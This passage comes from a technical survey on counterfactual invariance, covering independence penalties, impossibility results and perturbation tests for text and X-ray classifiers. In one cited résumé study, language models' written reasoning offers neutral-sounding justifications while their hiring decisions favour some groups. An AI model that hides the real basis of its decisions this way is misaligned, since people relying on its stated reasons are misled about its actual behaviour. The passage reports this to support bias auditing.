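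They also give a sufficient condition for a form of counterfactual invariance, whereas the conditions of Veitch and colleagues are only necessary. Let W be the observed characteristics in the counterfactual question "given that this person had characteristics W, would the prediction have been the same under another Z?" If the prediction is independent of Z and W given a suitable adjustment set S, its counterfactual distribution does not depend on Z.

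This guarantee requires a known graph and assumes that one could recover the random noise behind each relevant variable from the variable's value and its causes. It covers distributions of predictions, not each individual prediction. If W includes every input outside S, a deterministic predictor can satisfy the condition exactly only by ignoring all of those inputs. For the two text graphs of Veitch and colleagues, it would require Y and Z to be unconfounded, although Quinzan and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as the MMD penalty even when they are confounded.

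HSCIC is also expensive, because the model's representation of the input keeps changing during training, and the regressions that involve it have to be repeated on every minibatch. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, found a way to avoid this. Their measure, the Conditional Independence Regression Covariance (CIRCE), uses a result from 1980 by the statistician Jean-Jacques Daudin: X and Z are independent given Y exactly when

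E[ g(X) × (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y]) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The bracket is a residual, the part of h(Z, Y) that Y does not predict. It does not involve X, so one can estimate it before training begins:

1. On held-out data, regress kernel features of Z on Y.
2. For each example in a minibatch, subtract the regression's prediction to get the residual.
3. For each pair of examples, multiply the similarity of their representations, the similarity of their labels and the similarity of their residuals.
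4. Average these products over all pairs and use the result as the penalty.

The kernel features matter because a simpler measure, the Generalized Covariance Measure (GCM), can miss nonlinear dependence. GCM regresses Z itself on Y and measures correlation with the residual. Pogodin and colleagues tested it on a dataset of simple shapes, where the task was to predict a shape's vertical position and the horizontal position depended on the square of the residual. A symmetric variable is uncorrelated with its own square, so GCM did not detect the shortcut. CIRCE gave the lowest error when the association disappeared, followed by HSCIC, while GCM did poorly. When the relation was linear, GCM and CIRCE performed about equally well.

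CIRCE depends on the quality of the initial regression. If the residuals still contain information about Y, the penalty will discourage the model from predicting the label. Even under favourable assumptions, this source of error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of held-out examples, so halving it requires 16 times as many examples. CIRCE therefore suits problems where Y and Z have few dimensions and held-out data are plentiful.

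For anticausal problems, Kavak and colleagues use conditional distance correlation, which needs no initial regression. It measures whether, among examples with similar labels, those with distant values of Z also tend to have distant predictions. The result lies between 0 and 1 and, in the population, is zero only under conditional independence. Earlier ways of computing it needed a table with an entry for every triple of examples, or a billion entries for a minibatch of 1,000. Their version, sDISCO, rearranges the calculation to use only tables of pairs, and a second version, DISCO_m, saves memory by evaluating the measure around a random subset of the examples. Apart from λ, the user must choose only how close two labels must be to count as similar.

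### A comparison from 2026

The *DISCO* paper also compares most of these penalties. The table shows results for five of its six datasets, measured by the share of variance explained for the shapes, worst-group accuracy for MultiNLI, and accuracy averaged over the labels for the rest. A dash means the method cannot handle the dataset's continuous variables.

| Method | Shapes | Face angle | Sex from photographs | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
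|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.417 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.627 |
| Adversary | 0.467 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.356 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.716 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.516 |
| Group DRO | – | – | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.755 |
| DISCO_m | 0.688 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.751 |
| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 |

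Group DRO trains the model to do well on whichever combination of Y and Z currently has the highest loss, instead of using an independence penalty. It performs competitively when both variables have only a few values, and its results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI are within one standard deviation of sDISCO's. The distance-based penalties have a much clearer advantage on the shapes and face angles, where the variables are continuous.

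No method was best on every dataset. CIRCE was the best on Waterbirds but, like the adversary, did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. For every dataset except MultiNLI, Kavak and colleagues chose the settings using validation data without the spurious association, and a developer may not have such data. They gave most of the competing methods more settings to search than their own method, though.

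The weak result for conditional MMD on MultiNLI is surprising because the same penalty helped Veitch and colleagues so much on that dataset. MMD's sensitivity to small groups may explain the gap, as may differences between the experiments. These include the model, since Kavak and colleagues used TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Their image models were also small, mostly the 18-layer ResNet-18. None of the experiments with these penalties used a large language model, so it is unclear how much λ, the minibatch size or the ranking of the methods would change at that scale.

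## Checking whether a trained predictor is invariant

Training with the matching penalty pushes a model towards the right independence condition, but a model can meet that condition without being invariant, because changes to individual predictions in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall distribution.

The simplest example is an exclusive-or predictor, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins is 1. Suppose one coin is Z, and Z does not affect the other. Then half of the outputs are 1 whatever the value of Z, but changing Z changes every output.

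Accurate predictors can have the same fault. Suppose that, in an anticausal problem, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two features, C₁ and C₂, each match it in 90 percent of examples. Given the label, the features are independent of each other and of Z. A predictor that copies C₁ when Z = 1 and C₂ when Z = 0 has the same output distribution for both values of Z among examples with the same label, so the conditional penalty is zero. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, and no binary rule that uses only the two features is more accurate. But changing Z flips its prediction whenever the features disagree, which happens in 18 percent of examples.

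### Three definitions of invariance

In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans call the strict condition almost-sure invariance when it applies to any outcome, and functional invariance when the outcome is a prediction f(X). The weaker condition, distributional invariance, can also be stated given a set of variables W. It then requires the outcome to have the same distribution under z as under z′ among individuals with the same W and the same actual Z.

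Distributional invariance guarantees almost-sure invariance only if W includes the outcome itself, which here is the prediction. Among individuals whose actual prediction is 1, the distribution under the other value of Z matches only if they all still receive a 1, so changes in individual predictions cannot cancel out. Conditioning on the whole input X has the same effect because X determines the prediction. Functional invariance is therefore equivalent to distributional invariance given X.

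The training penalties enforce a weaker version of counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans show that if W is a valid adjustment set, f(X) ⊥ Z | W is equivalent to distributional invariance given W. In the exclusive-or example, the empty set is valid, so the predictor is distributionally invariant over the whole population, even though changing Z changes its prediction for every individual.

### How much independence leaves open

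To measure the gap, Fawkes and Evans analyse an unconfounded model with two variables, a binary Z and a binary outcome that Z affects. Let the outcome be the prediction, and let p be the share of predictions equal to 0. Suppose p is the same for both values of Z, so the independence holds.

Each case belongs to one of four types, depending on how its prediction responds to Z. The data determine p but leave one unknown, λ, which is the share of cases that would receive a prediction of 0 whatever the value of Z. No type can have a negative share, so λ lies between max(0, 2p − 1) and p.

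| Response to Z | Share of cases | p = 0.5, λ = 0 | p = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | p = 0.9, λ = 0.8 | p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | λ | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Always 1 | 1 − 2p + λ | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Same as Z | p − λ | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Opposite of Z | p − λ | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **Total unaffected by Z** | 1 − 2p + 2λ | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The two columns with p = 0.5 produce identical data, but Z changes every prediction in one and none in the other. Values of λ between those in the two columns can make the share of predictions that Z changes anything from 0 to 1.

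With p = 0.9, changing Z leaves the prediction unchanged in at least 80 percent of cases, but this bound comes from the base rate. Only 10 percent of predictions are 1 under each value of Z, and a prediction that changes must be 1 under one of them, so at most 20 percent can change. A similar bound holds without independence. If 90 percent of predictions are 0 at one value of Z and 80 percent are 0 at the other, at least 70 percent are unchanged.

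The bound can also be misleading. When p = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, no case receives a 1 under both values of Z. If this were a screening model for a rare disease, every positive result would become negative if Z changed, even though 80 percent of patients would get the same result.

Failing an independence test is more informative than passing one, because a failure can refute invariance, while a pass only leaves it possible. In the example with 90 and 80 percent, changing Z must change the prediction in at least 10 percent of cases.

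Fawkes and Evans use this model to prove that no set of independences bounds the share of cases unaffected by Z, even when the outcome is binary. The proof adds unrelated variables to the model with p = 0.5, so that every possible independence holds while the share can still take any value. The result also holds for non-constant binary predictors.

Second, among discrete models that satisfy the independences, those with almost-sure invariance have measure zero. A model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over them would be invariant with probability zero. This is because invariance is a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities, and such an equation holds either everywhere or on a set of measure zero. It does not hold everywhere, since in the two-variable model only the endpoint λ = p gives invariance.

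The second result is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns exact invariance. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.499, 99.8 percent of cases are unaffected, which would satisfy most users. The first result matters more in practice because no one can tell from the data whether λ is 0.499 or 0.

### When Z affects every variable

Fawkes and Evans also show (Proposition 4.6) that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it is a function of variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly.

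There are exceptions, but they are fragile. Suppose that changing Z from 0 to 1 always adds exactly 2 to a number X. Changing Z then never affects whether X is odd or even, so a predictor that uses only X's parity is invariant. If the change occasionally added 3 instead, the predictor would no longer be invariant.

The proof again uses polynomials. For any function that uses an affected variable, there is a model in which Z switches that variable between two values that give different outputs. The invariance equation fails for that model and, because it is polynomial, for almost all others. Discrete variables allow only finitely many functions, so the exceptions for all of them together still have measure zero.

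If Z affects every variable, in almost all of these models the invariant part X⊥Z contains no information and only constant predictors are invariant. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, because many researchers argue that race or sex affects nearly everything on record about a person.

How the proposition applies to text depends on what counts as a variable. Suppose a reviewer's mood affects the tone of a review but not its topic. A predictor based on topic is invariant if topic and tone are separate variables. If the whole review is one variable, mood affects it, and the same predictor becomes one of the rare exceptions to the proposition. An analyst who wants a useful invariant predictor therefore has to argue that some part of the input is not affected by Z.

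### Whether structure and experience close the gap

One could reply that real inputs have more structure than a model drawn at random, and Silva gives an example in which structure is enough to make a predictor invariant. Suppose X = Z + ε, where each person's noise term ε is the same whatever the value of Z. The predictor X − Z equals ε, so it is both independent of Z and invariant. If each person instead had a different noise term for each value of Z, X − Z would no longer be invariant, and even a randomised experiment might not distinguish the two cases. An analyst who relies on such structure therefore needs reasons from outside the data to believe it exists.

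A second reply is that matched penalties work in practice. In Veitch and colleagues' suffix test, where the counterfactuals were exact, few predictions changed under the matched penalty.

A likely explanation is that trained models often use a spurious factor in a simple way. If the score is g(X⊥Z) + bZ, and X⊥Z is independent of Z, the average score differs by b between the two values of Z, so the penalty is zero only if b = 0. Exclusive-or predictors can depend on Z and still have zero penalty because they combine Z with other features in a way that leaves the average score unchanged.

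The prediction loss can also discourage dependence on Z. In the example with C₁ and C₂, a model that outputs probabilities gets a lower cross-entropy by predicting 50 percent when the features disagree than by using Z to choose between them. These arguments suggest that severe failures are less likely, but they do not show that any particular model is invariant.

Cancelling changes occur in the kinds of system that people deploy. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring with synthetic résumés. Each résumé had eight versions that differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled different combinations of race and gender. A language model, Gemma, summarised each version in three factual sentences and one evaluative sentence, then a second model scored the applicant's fit for a job from 1 to 10.

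When GPT-4o-mini judged the résumés directly, its scores differed systematically between the groups. When it read only the evaluative sentences, a standard statistical test found no group differences, so an auditor comparing group averages would have preferred this procedure, even though more individual decisions depended on the name. With a pass mark of 6, the share of pairs of versions that received different decisions rose from 5.6 to 8.8 percent. With Gemma as the judge, it rose from 2.9 to 10.2 percent.

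### A perturbation test

Independence tests cannot settle the matter, but a trained predictor will run on any input, including a good approximation to X(z′). An analyst can therefore run a systematic stress test, also called a perturbation test:

1. Check the matching independence condition on held-out data. A clear violation rules out invariance, provided that the causal graph is right.
2. Decide what a change in Z should alter and what it should leave alone, then edit each test input accordingly.
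3. Inspect a sample of the edits to confirm that they changed Z and preserved everything else.
4. Run the predictor on both versions and record the change for each case.
5. Measure how much the predictions change when Z stays the same.
6. Repeat the test with other kinds of edit, and in the settings where people will use the predictor.

The edits should include values of Z that are rare or absent in the training data. Veitch and colleagues note that if the data do not contain every value of Z, predictions can look independent of Z even though Z affects them.

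### Choosing the edits

Swapping words from a list is easy to do and to inspect, but it tests only those words. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, studied classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. In one experiment, they set a word-counting classifier's weights on listed gender words to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect on its predictions, so the test showed no bias for any occupation. For most occupations, however, the classifier still recognised women and men in that occupation at different rates, because other words in the biographies carry information about gender.

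Step 1 of the test would have detected this. The occupation affects the biography, so the problem is anticausal, and an invariant predictor should recognise women and men in the same occupation equally often. (A common cause of gender and the legitimate content of the biography could also make these rates differ.) In the trained language models that Chen and colleagues tested, the two kinds of measurement sometimes gave opposite results for which gender the model favoured, for example with DJs and pastors.

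A language model can rewrite a whole text to change a broader property such as sentiment, but it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with reward models, which score responses as a stand-in for human preferences. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalises an initial vowel.

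To fix this, they rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of Z, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites of this review had correct spelling, and both scored −5.6. Across the dataset, the estimated effect of an initial vowel stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while estimates from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

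The correction assumes that the unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of Z. The method estimates an average effect, which would be zero for an exclusive-or predictor even though its output depends on Z. An analyst can instead compare the two rewrites case by case, but then random differences between them don't average out. Someone still has to read the rewrites, because there is no objective standard for a good one.

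### Counting the changes

To detect changes that cancel, the analyst should count flipped decisions or average the absolute changes in score, instead of averaging signed differences. With more than two versions of each case, the analyst can compute the share of pairs whose decisions differ. Nghiem and colleagues had eight versions, which make 28 pairs, so if k versions pass, the share is k(8 − k)/28. This is 25 percent when one version's decision differs from the other seven, and 57 percent when the decisions split evenly.

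Some of these changes may have nothing to do with Z. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Nghiem and colleagues also ran each résumé twice under the same name as a baseline. For the three open models they tested, large shifts in the tone of the evaluative sentence were more common when the name changed than when it stayed the same. But 72 to 88 percent of the cases with large shifts under a name change also had large shifts between identical runs. For a deterministic classifier, harmless edits such as paraphrases can provide the baseline.

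The number of test cases also limits the conclusion. If the prediction flips in none of n independent pairs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true flip rate is about 3/n, so 300 pairs without a flip are compatible with a rate of 1 percent.

### Generated counterfactual images

Researchers train generative models to change a patient's age, sex or race in an X-ray, because no simple edit can do it. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) built a generator designed to separate information about a patient's race from the rest of a chest X-ray, then regenerate the image as if the patient were of a different race. They use a statistical test to compare the classifier's predictions across the versions.

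Ma and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. It flagged 96.1 percent of the classifiers whose predictions Z affected in more than about a fifth of cases, and 22.0 percent of the others. They count the 22.0 percent as false alarms, but some of those classifiers did respond to Z in fewer cases. Tests of demographic parity and equality of opportunity (equal detection rates among people with the disease) were much less reliable.

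The detection rates were similar on two collections of real X-rays, but this is weaker evidence because the measure of true bias relied on the generator's representation of the images. The generator was also imperfect. In a separate check, 89 to 94 percent of its images registered as the intended race, depending on the race and the collection.

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, measure the size of the response instead of testing only whether there is one. Robin Evans, who proved the impossibility results with Fawkes, is a co-author. For each chest X-ray, they generate 16 versions, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and hold the disease fixed. They then calculate:

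- how much the predicted probability of disease varies across the versions;
- how often the decision differs from the decision on the original image;
- the average loss across the versions, and the loss on the worst of them;
- the average prediction across the versions, and how often it leads to a different decision from the original image.

The average prediction would be invariant if the generator were perfect, because it would be the same whichever version the hospital had recorded. Only the losses require knowing who has the disease, so a hospital could use the other measures on new patients before any diagnosis.

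To test the measures, Ibrahim and colleagues made classifiers increasingly dependent on sex or age, in nine steps. On one collection of X-rays, ordinary test loss rose in an average of 6.33 of the nine steps, while the average loss across generated versions rose in 8.66. On a second collection, the original classifier's flip rate was 14.3 percent. It rose to 18.8 percent when they added 1 to the log-odds of disease for women, and to 24.3 percent when they added 2.

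Smaller biases were harder to detect. One classifier was trained on data that lacked 80 percent of the men with the disease and 80 percent of the women without it. Its flip rate was 14.6 percent, almost the same as the original classifier's 14.3 percent. It is also unclear how much of that 14.3 percent came from the classifier and how much from flaws in the generated images. The flip rate is therefore more useful for comparing models under one generator than as an absolute measure of invariance. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using their measures alongside checks of the generator and tests on outside data.

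### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Passing an invariance test shows that a predictor is invariant only for the edits, inputs and settings tested. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in names signalling race or gender, along with instructions to avoid bias. The models showed little bias in simple prompts. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

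Removing the names did not solve the problem, because the models also responded to the college a candidate had attended. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, since it gave neutral-sounding justifications. All of these models could have passed a test that varied only the names and used a simpler prompt than an employer would.

If predictions change more than they do in the baseline runs, the predictor is responding to something in the edit, but that may be a side effect such as corrected spelling. The edit may also have changed the correct label, in which case an accurate predictor should change its answer. Before calling the result a violation of invariance, the analyst should read the pairs whose predictions flipped and check that they differ only in Z and its effects.

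## When an invariant predictor does better on new data

People often want an invariant predictor because they expect to use it on data where the spurious factor is no longer associated with the same labels. The matching penalty improved performance on such data in the review experiments, and Veitch and colleagues also proved when to expect this improvement.

### Causally compatible distributions

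No predictor works well on every dataset, so any guarantee must be limited to specified changes in the data. Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies, and differ only in how the confounder is distributed or in which examples enter the data.

For example, a site whose training data contain few books may later handle mostly books, which changes the distribution of the confounder. A model trained on films with at least 100 reviews may later score all films, which changes the selection rule. Either change can weaken, eliminate or reverse the correlation between Y and Z. The causal relations must stay the same, so the guarantee would not cover a new group of customers who express displeasure differently.

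### Why the best invariant predictor stays the best

Consider the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. According to Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues, it also has the lowest expected loss of all invariant predictors on any causally compatible distribution, provided that one of these conditions holds:

- the problem is anticausal;
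- the problem is in the causal direction, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
- the problem is in the causal direction, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the invariant part of the input and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor can use only X⊥Z. Under both losses, the best prediction from X⊥Z is the average label given X⊥Z, written E[Y | X⊥Z]. For a binary label this is the probability that Y = 1. The theorem therefore holds if E[Y | X⊥Z] is the same in both distributions.

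In an anticausal problem, P(Y | X⊥Z) is proportional to P(X⊥Z | Y) × P(Y) by Bayes' rule. The label frequencies P(Y) are the same in the training and new data by definition. P(X⊥Z | Y) is also the same, because conditioning on Y blocks every path from X⊥Z to the confounder and the selection variable. P(Y | X⊥Z) is therefore the same in both. This argument also works for selection in the causal direction, because a purely spurious association leaves no open path through the rest of the text.

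Confounding in the causal direction needs a different argument, because Y is then a collider and conditioning on it connects X⊥Z with the confounder U. The additive condition says that

Y = g(X⊥Z) + h(U) + noise,

where the noise averages zero for every value of X⊥Z. Since X⊥Z is independent of U, it follows that E[Y | X⊥Z] = g(X⊥Z) + E[h(U)]. Averaging over all examples gives E[Y] = E[g(X⊥Z)] + E[h(U)]. E[Y] is the same in both distributions because the label frequencies are, and E[g(X⊥Z)] is the same because the confounder does not affect X⊥Z. E[h(U)] must then be the same as well, and so must the best invariant prediction.

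The same facts imply that an invariant predictor's expected loss is the same on every compatible distribution. An analyst can therefore use held-out training data to estimate its loss on new data.

### How an interaction breaks the guarantee

Suppose a site predicts whether readers will find a review helpful, and the invariant part of the text is whether the review is technical. Half of the electronics reviews and half of the book reviews are technical. Readers find 80 percent of technical electronics reviews helpful and 20 percent of nontechnical ones. For book reviews, these percentages are reversed. Product type also affects sentiment, so it is a confounder.

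If 90 percent of the training reviews concern electronics, 74 percent of technical reviews are helpful (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), compared with 26 percent of non-technical reviews. The best invariant predictor labels technical reviews helpful and the others unhelpful, and is right 74 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the site's reviews later concern books, the same predictor is right 26 percent of the time. In both periods, half of all reviews are helpful, so the two distributions are causally compatible.

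Additivity can also fail in a milder way. In logistic regression, a standard model for binary labels, effects add in log-odds but not in probabilities. Let C be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the log-odds of Y = 1 be 2C + U. If U is always 0, Y = 1 in 88 percent of cases with C = +1. If U is +3 or −3 with equal probability, Y = 1 in only 63 percent of those cases, although the overall label frequency is still one half. The invariant predictor would still rank cases correctly, but its probabilities would be wrong.

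Wang and Veitch conclude that invariance alone guarantees nothing about performance in new domains under this causal structure. An analyst who has recorded the product type could fit a separate relation for each type, but this does not help with an unrecorded confounder.

### When invariance discards useful information

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with each other. An analyst who knows only that the new data are causally compatible might instead want the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss, whether or not it is invariant. Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss. It does if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data satisfy overlap, meaning that no value of Z always comes with the same label.

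In an anticausal problem with a binary label, overlap ensures that some selection rule would produce a compatible distribution in which Y and Z are unrelated. In that distribution Z carries no information about the label, and because the association is purely spurious, neither does the rest of the text once X⊥Z is known. The best invariant predictor therefore has the lowest loss of any predictor on that distribution. Its loss is the same on every other compatible distribution, so no other predictor can have a lower worst-case loss. Veitch and colleagues make a similar point in their proof, where a predictor that does better by using a positive correlation between Y and Z does worse when the correlation is negative.

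Without overlap, using Z can be safe. If every horror film in the population were bad, the link between genre and quality would hold however films were selected from it.

The counterexample for associations that are not purely spurious is X = AND(Y, Z), which equals 1 only when both Y and Z equal 1. Suppose the phrase "faded in the wash" appears exactly when the product is a garment (Y = 1) and the customer is dissatisfied (Z = 1). The model sees only whether the phrase is present. If the customer had been satisfied, the phrase would not have appeared, so an invariant predictor must give the same score with or without it. The predictor is therefore constant, even though the product is always a garment when the phrase appears.

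If Y and Z are independent fair coins, the constant predictor is right half the time, while a rule that predicts "garment" only when the phrase appears is right 75 percent of the time. In any compatible distribution, half the products are garments, and the rule is always right about the other half. Its worst case is a tie with the constant predictor, which happens if no garment buyer is ever dissatisfied.

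A similar problem arises in the causal direction, where the detail that enthusiasm prompts may be useful in every domain. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) describes a related failure in a different setting, where a predictor that uses all the stable information has a larger squared error than one that ignores the input.

### Equal error rates and stable performance

Stable performance does not require full invariance. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, studied anticausal problems with a binary label and a binary Z. Let R(z, y) be a predictor's average loss among examples with Z = z and Y = y. Its overall loss is

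Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(Z = 0 | Y = y) R(0, y) + P(Z = 1 | Y = y) R(1, y)].

A compatible shift changes only the weights P(Z | Y). If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, then R(0, y) = R(1, y) for each label y, so changing the weights doesn't change the loss. Conversely, if the loss is the same for all possible weights, then R(0, y) and R(1, y) must be equal for each y.

So for yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy, equalized odds and stable accuracy are the same requirement. For predicted probabilities, they match only approximately, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of predictions. Makar and D'Amour also prove that, if the association is purely spurious and the invariant part can be recovered from the input, the best predictor with a stable loss satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

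The earlier predictor, which copies C₁ when Z = 1 and C₂ when Z = 0, is stable but not invariant. Changing Z flips 18 percent of its predictions, but it is 90 percent accurate for every combination of Y and Z, and therefore on every compatible distribution. This is acceptable to a developer who cares only about accuracy on new data, but not to someone who wants each individual's result to be unaffected by Z.

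Makar and D'Amour tested these results on chest X-rays. In training, 90 percent of pneumonia patients were women and 90 percent of healthy patients were men. In the six test sets, these shares ranged from 10 to 95 percent. An ordinary network did best on data like its training data, but it got worse fastest as the shares changed. Models closer to equalized odds had losses that varied less across the test sets. The unweighted marginal penalty brought the average predictions for women and men closer together than reweighting with a marginal penalty did. However, the loss of the model trained with the unweighted penalty varied more, because that model had learned to depend on sex in the opposite direction.

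The conditional penalty again did worse than the reweighted one because its estimates from small groups did not carry over to new data. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional penalty on training and validation data and switching to the reweighted method if the two values differ greatly.

### When the sources of the data change

Datasets often combine several sources, and the source can be the spurious factor. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study what they call provenance shift, in which the label frequencies within each source change. For example, a hospital may first contribute only notes selected as likely to mention drug abuse, and later all its notes. A model that recognises the hospital's style would then predict drug abuse too often.

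Tan and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor has the same expected loss across such shifts if the overall label frequencies stay fixed. In the causal direction, they also require the association to be purely spurious and that changing the source would not change any example's label.

They then compared training methods on three text datasets: notes on drug abuse, hospital notes used to predict death, and hate speech. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data for some of the methods.

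| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Discarding examples to balance Y and Z | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Repeating examples to balance Y and Z | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Adversary that conditions on the label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

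Balancing the data was more effective than any of these penalties. The MMD result is weak evidence about the conditional penalty, because this version of MMD compares whole sources rather than examples with the same label. But the adversary does condition on the label, and on average it was no better than ordinary training. Balancing is therefore the better method to try first on an anticausal problem with enough examples in every group.

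Within each dataset, the strength of the association in the test data explained 86 to 97 percent of the variation in accuracy after the shift. Worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy after the shift. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend resampling held-out data at several strengths of association before deployment to see how quickly performance falls.

### Using information that invariance would discard

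One response to the cost of invariance is to let Z affect the prediction as much as it affects the label. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, first estimate T, the average causal effect of an attribute on the label. They then train on pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ in that attribute, with the penalty

[(f(x) − f(x′)) − T]².

If T = 0, the penalty applies to any response to the attribute. If enthusiasm makes a review 10 percentage points more likely to be helpful, a model incurs no penalty when its predicted probability rises by the same amount.

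T is hard to estimate. In one synthetic dataset with a hidden confounder, the spurious attribute had no effect on the label, but when its correlation with the label was high (0.9 on a scale where 0.5 means none), two estimators gave effects of 0.49 and 0.58. Kumar and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method tolerates such errors in a linear model with separate features for each attribute, as long as the estimated effects of real causes exceed those of spurious attributes by a large enough factor. But that version shrinks each weight according to the estimated effect, whereas the penalty above would push the model to respond to a spurious attribute by the full 0.58.

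In experiments on handwritten digits and tweets, models trained with the method responded less to the spurious attribute than competing models, with accuracy similar to ordinary training. The garment example shows why the method has no guarantee for anticausal problems. Dissatisfaction does not cause a product to be a garment, so T = 0 and the model must still ignore the informative phrase.

Another response is to keep the unstable information separate and learn how to use it in each new domain. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, train a predictor of the form

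f(X) = g(X) + M h(X),

where g should depend only on the invariant part of the input and h only on the rest. The matrix M differs between domains, and a few labelled examples are enough to estimate it. The method does not require Z to be recorded, but it needs several training domains. To separate g from h, it penalizes correlation between them among examples with the same label. This assumes that the two parts of the input are independent given Y, so the invariant part must not affect the rest.

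The table shows accuracy in a new domain, before and after adapting to 10 labelled examples. In the first two tests, the stable feature could predict the label 75 percent of the time. The unstable feature agreed with the label 95 and 70 percent of the time in the training domains but 10 percent in the new one, so a model that learned to reverse it could reach 90 percent. In the last test, Jiang and Veitch deliberately let the invariant part affect the rest of the input.

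| Method | Synthetic data | Coloured digits | Assumed independence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% → 12% | 28% → 27% | 12% → 12% |
| IRM | 75% → 74% | 60% → 60% | 70% → 70% |
| Jiang and Veitch | 75% → 89% | 70% → 85% | 44% → 64% |

Adaptation recovers most of what invariance discards when the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the supposedly invariant predictor does worse than guessing, and even after adaptation it does worse than IRM. For the coloured digits, the researchers chose their settings on a validation domain where the association had already reversed, and a developer may not have such a domain.

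*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a method that adapts without new labels. It learns which patterns in unlabelled inputs indicate that the unstable features are still reliable, and chooses features accordingly. It can learn this only if some training environments disrupted the usual relation.

### When label frequencies also change

Causally compatible distributions have the same label frequencies, but real domains often have different ones. In an anticausal problem, the invariant predictor's loss in the new domain equals its training loss with each example weighted by Q(Y) / P(Y), where P and Q are the old and new label frequencies. Wang and Veitch conclude that a small shift in these frequencies does little harm. For example, if no label becomes more than 20 percent more common, the loss rises by at most 20 percent.

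Large shifts in label frequency require a correction. Suppose a feature C matches a balanced binary label Y in 90 percent of cases. The best invariant predictor then gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.9 when C = 1. If only 10 percent of new cases have Y = 1, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 0.5. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that IRM's search for a single optimal predictor conflicts with Bayes' rule in this situation.

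The analyst can estimate the new frequency π without labels. C equals 1 in 90 percent of cases with Y = 1 and in 10 percent of the others, so the share of new cases with C = 1 is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). If that share is 18 percent, π is 10 percent. This calculation requires that the error rates not depend on Z. If a predictor used Z, its error rates would change with the association, and the estimate would be wrong.

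In the causal direction, the right correction depends on why the frequencies changed. If C causes the label and has become more common, the relation between C and Y is unchanged, so no correction is needed. If the distribution of an additive confounder has changed, the analyst should add the change in overall label frequency to every prediction. In the earlier example with P(Y = 1) = 0.5 + 0.3C + 0.15Z, if the share of cases with the favourable value of the confounder rises from 50 to 90 percent, the share with Y = 1 rises from 50 to 62 percent. The correct prediction for C = +1 then rises from 0.80 to 0.92, whereas the anticausal correction would give 0.87.

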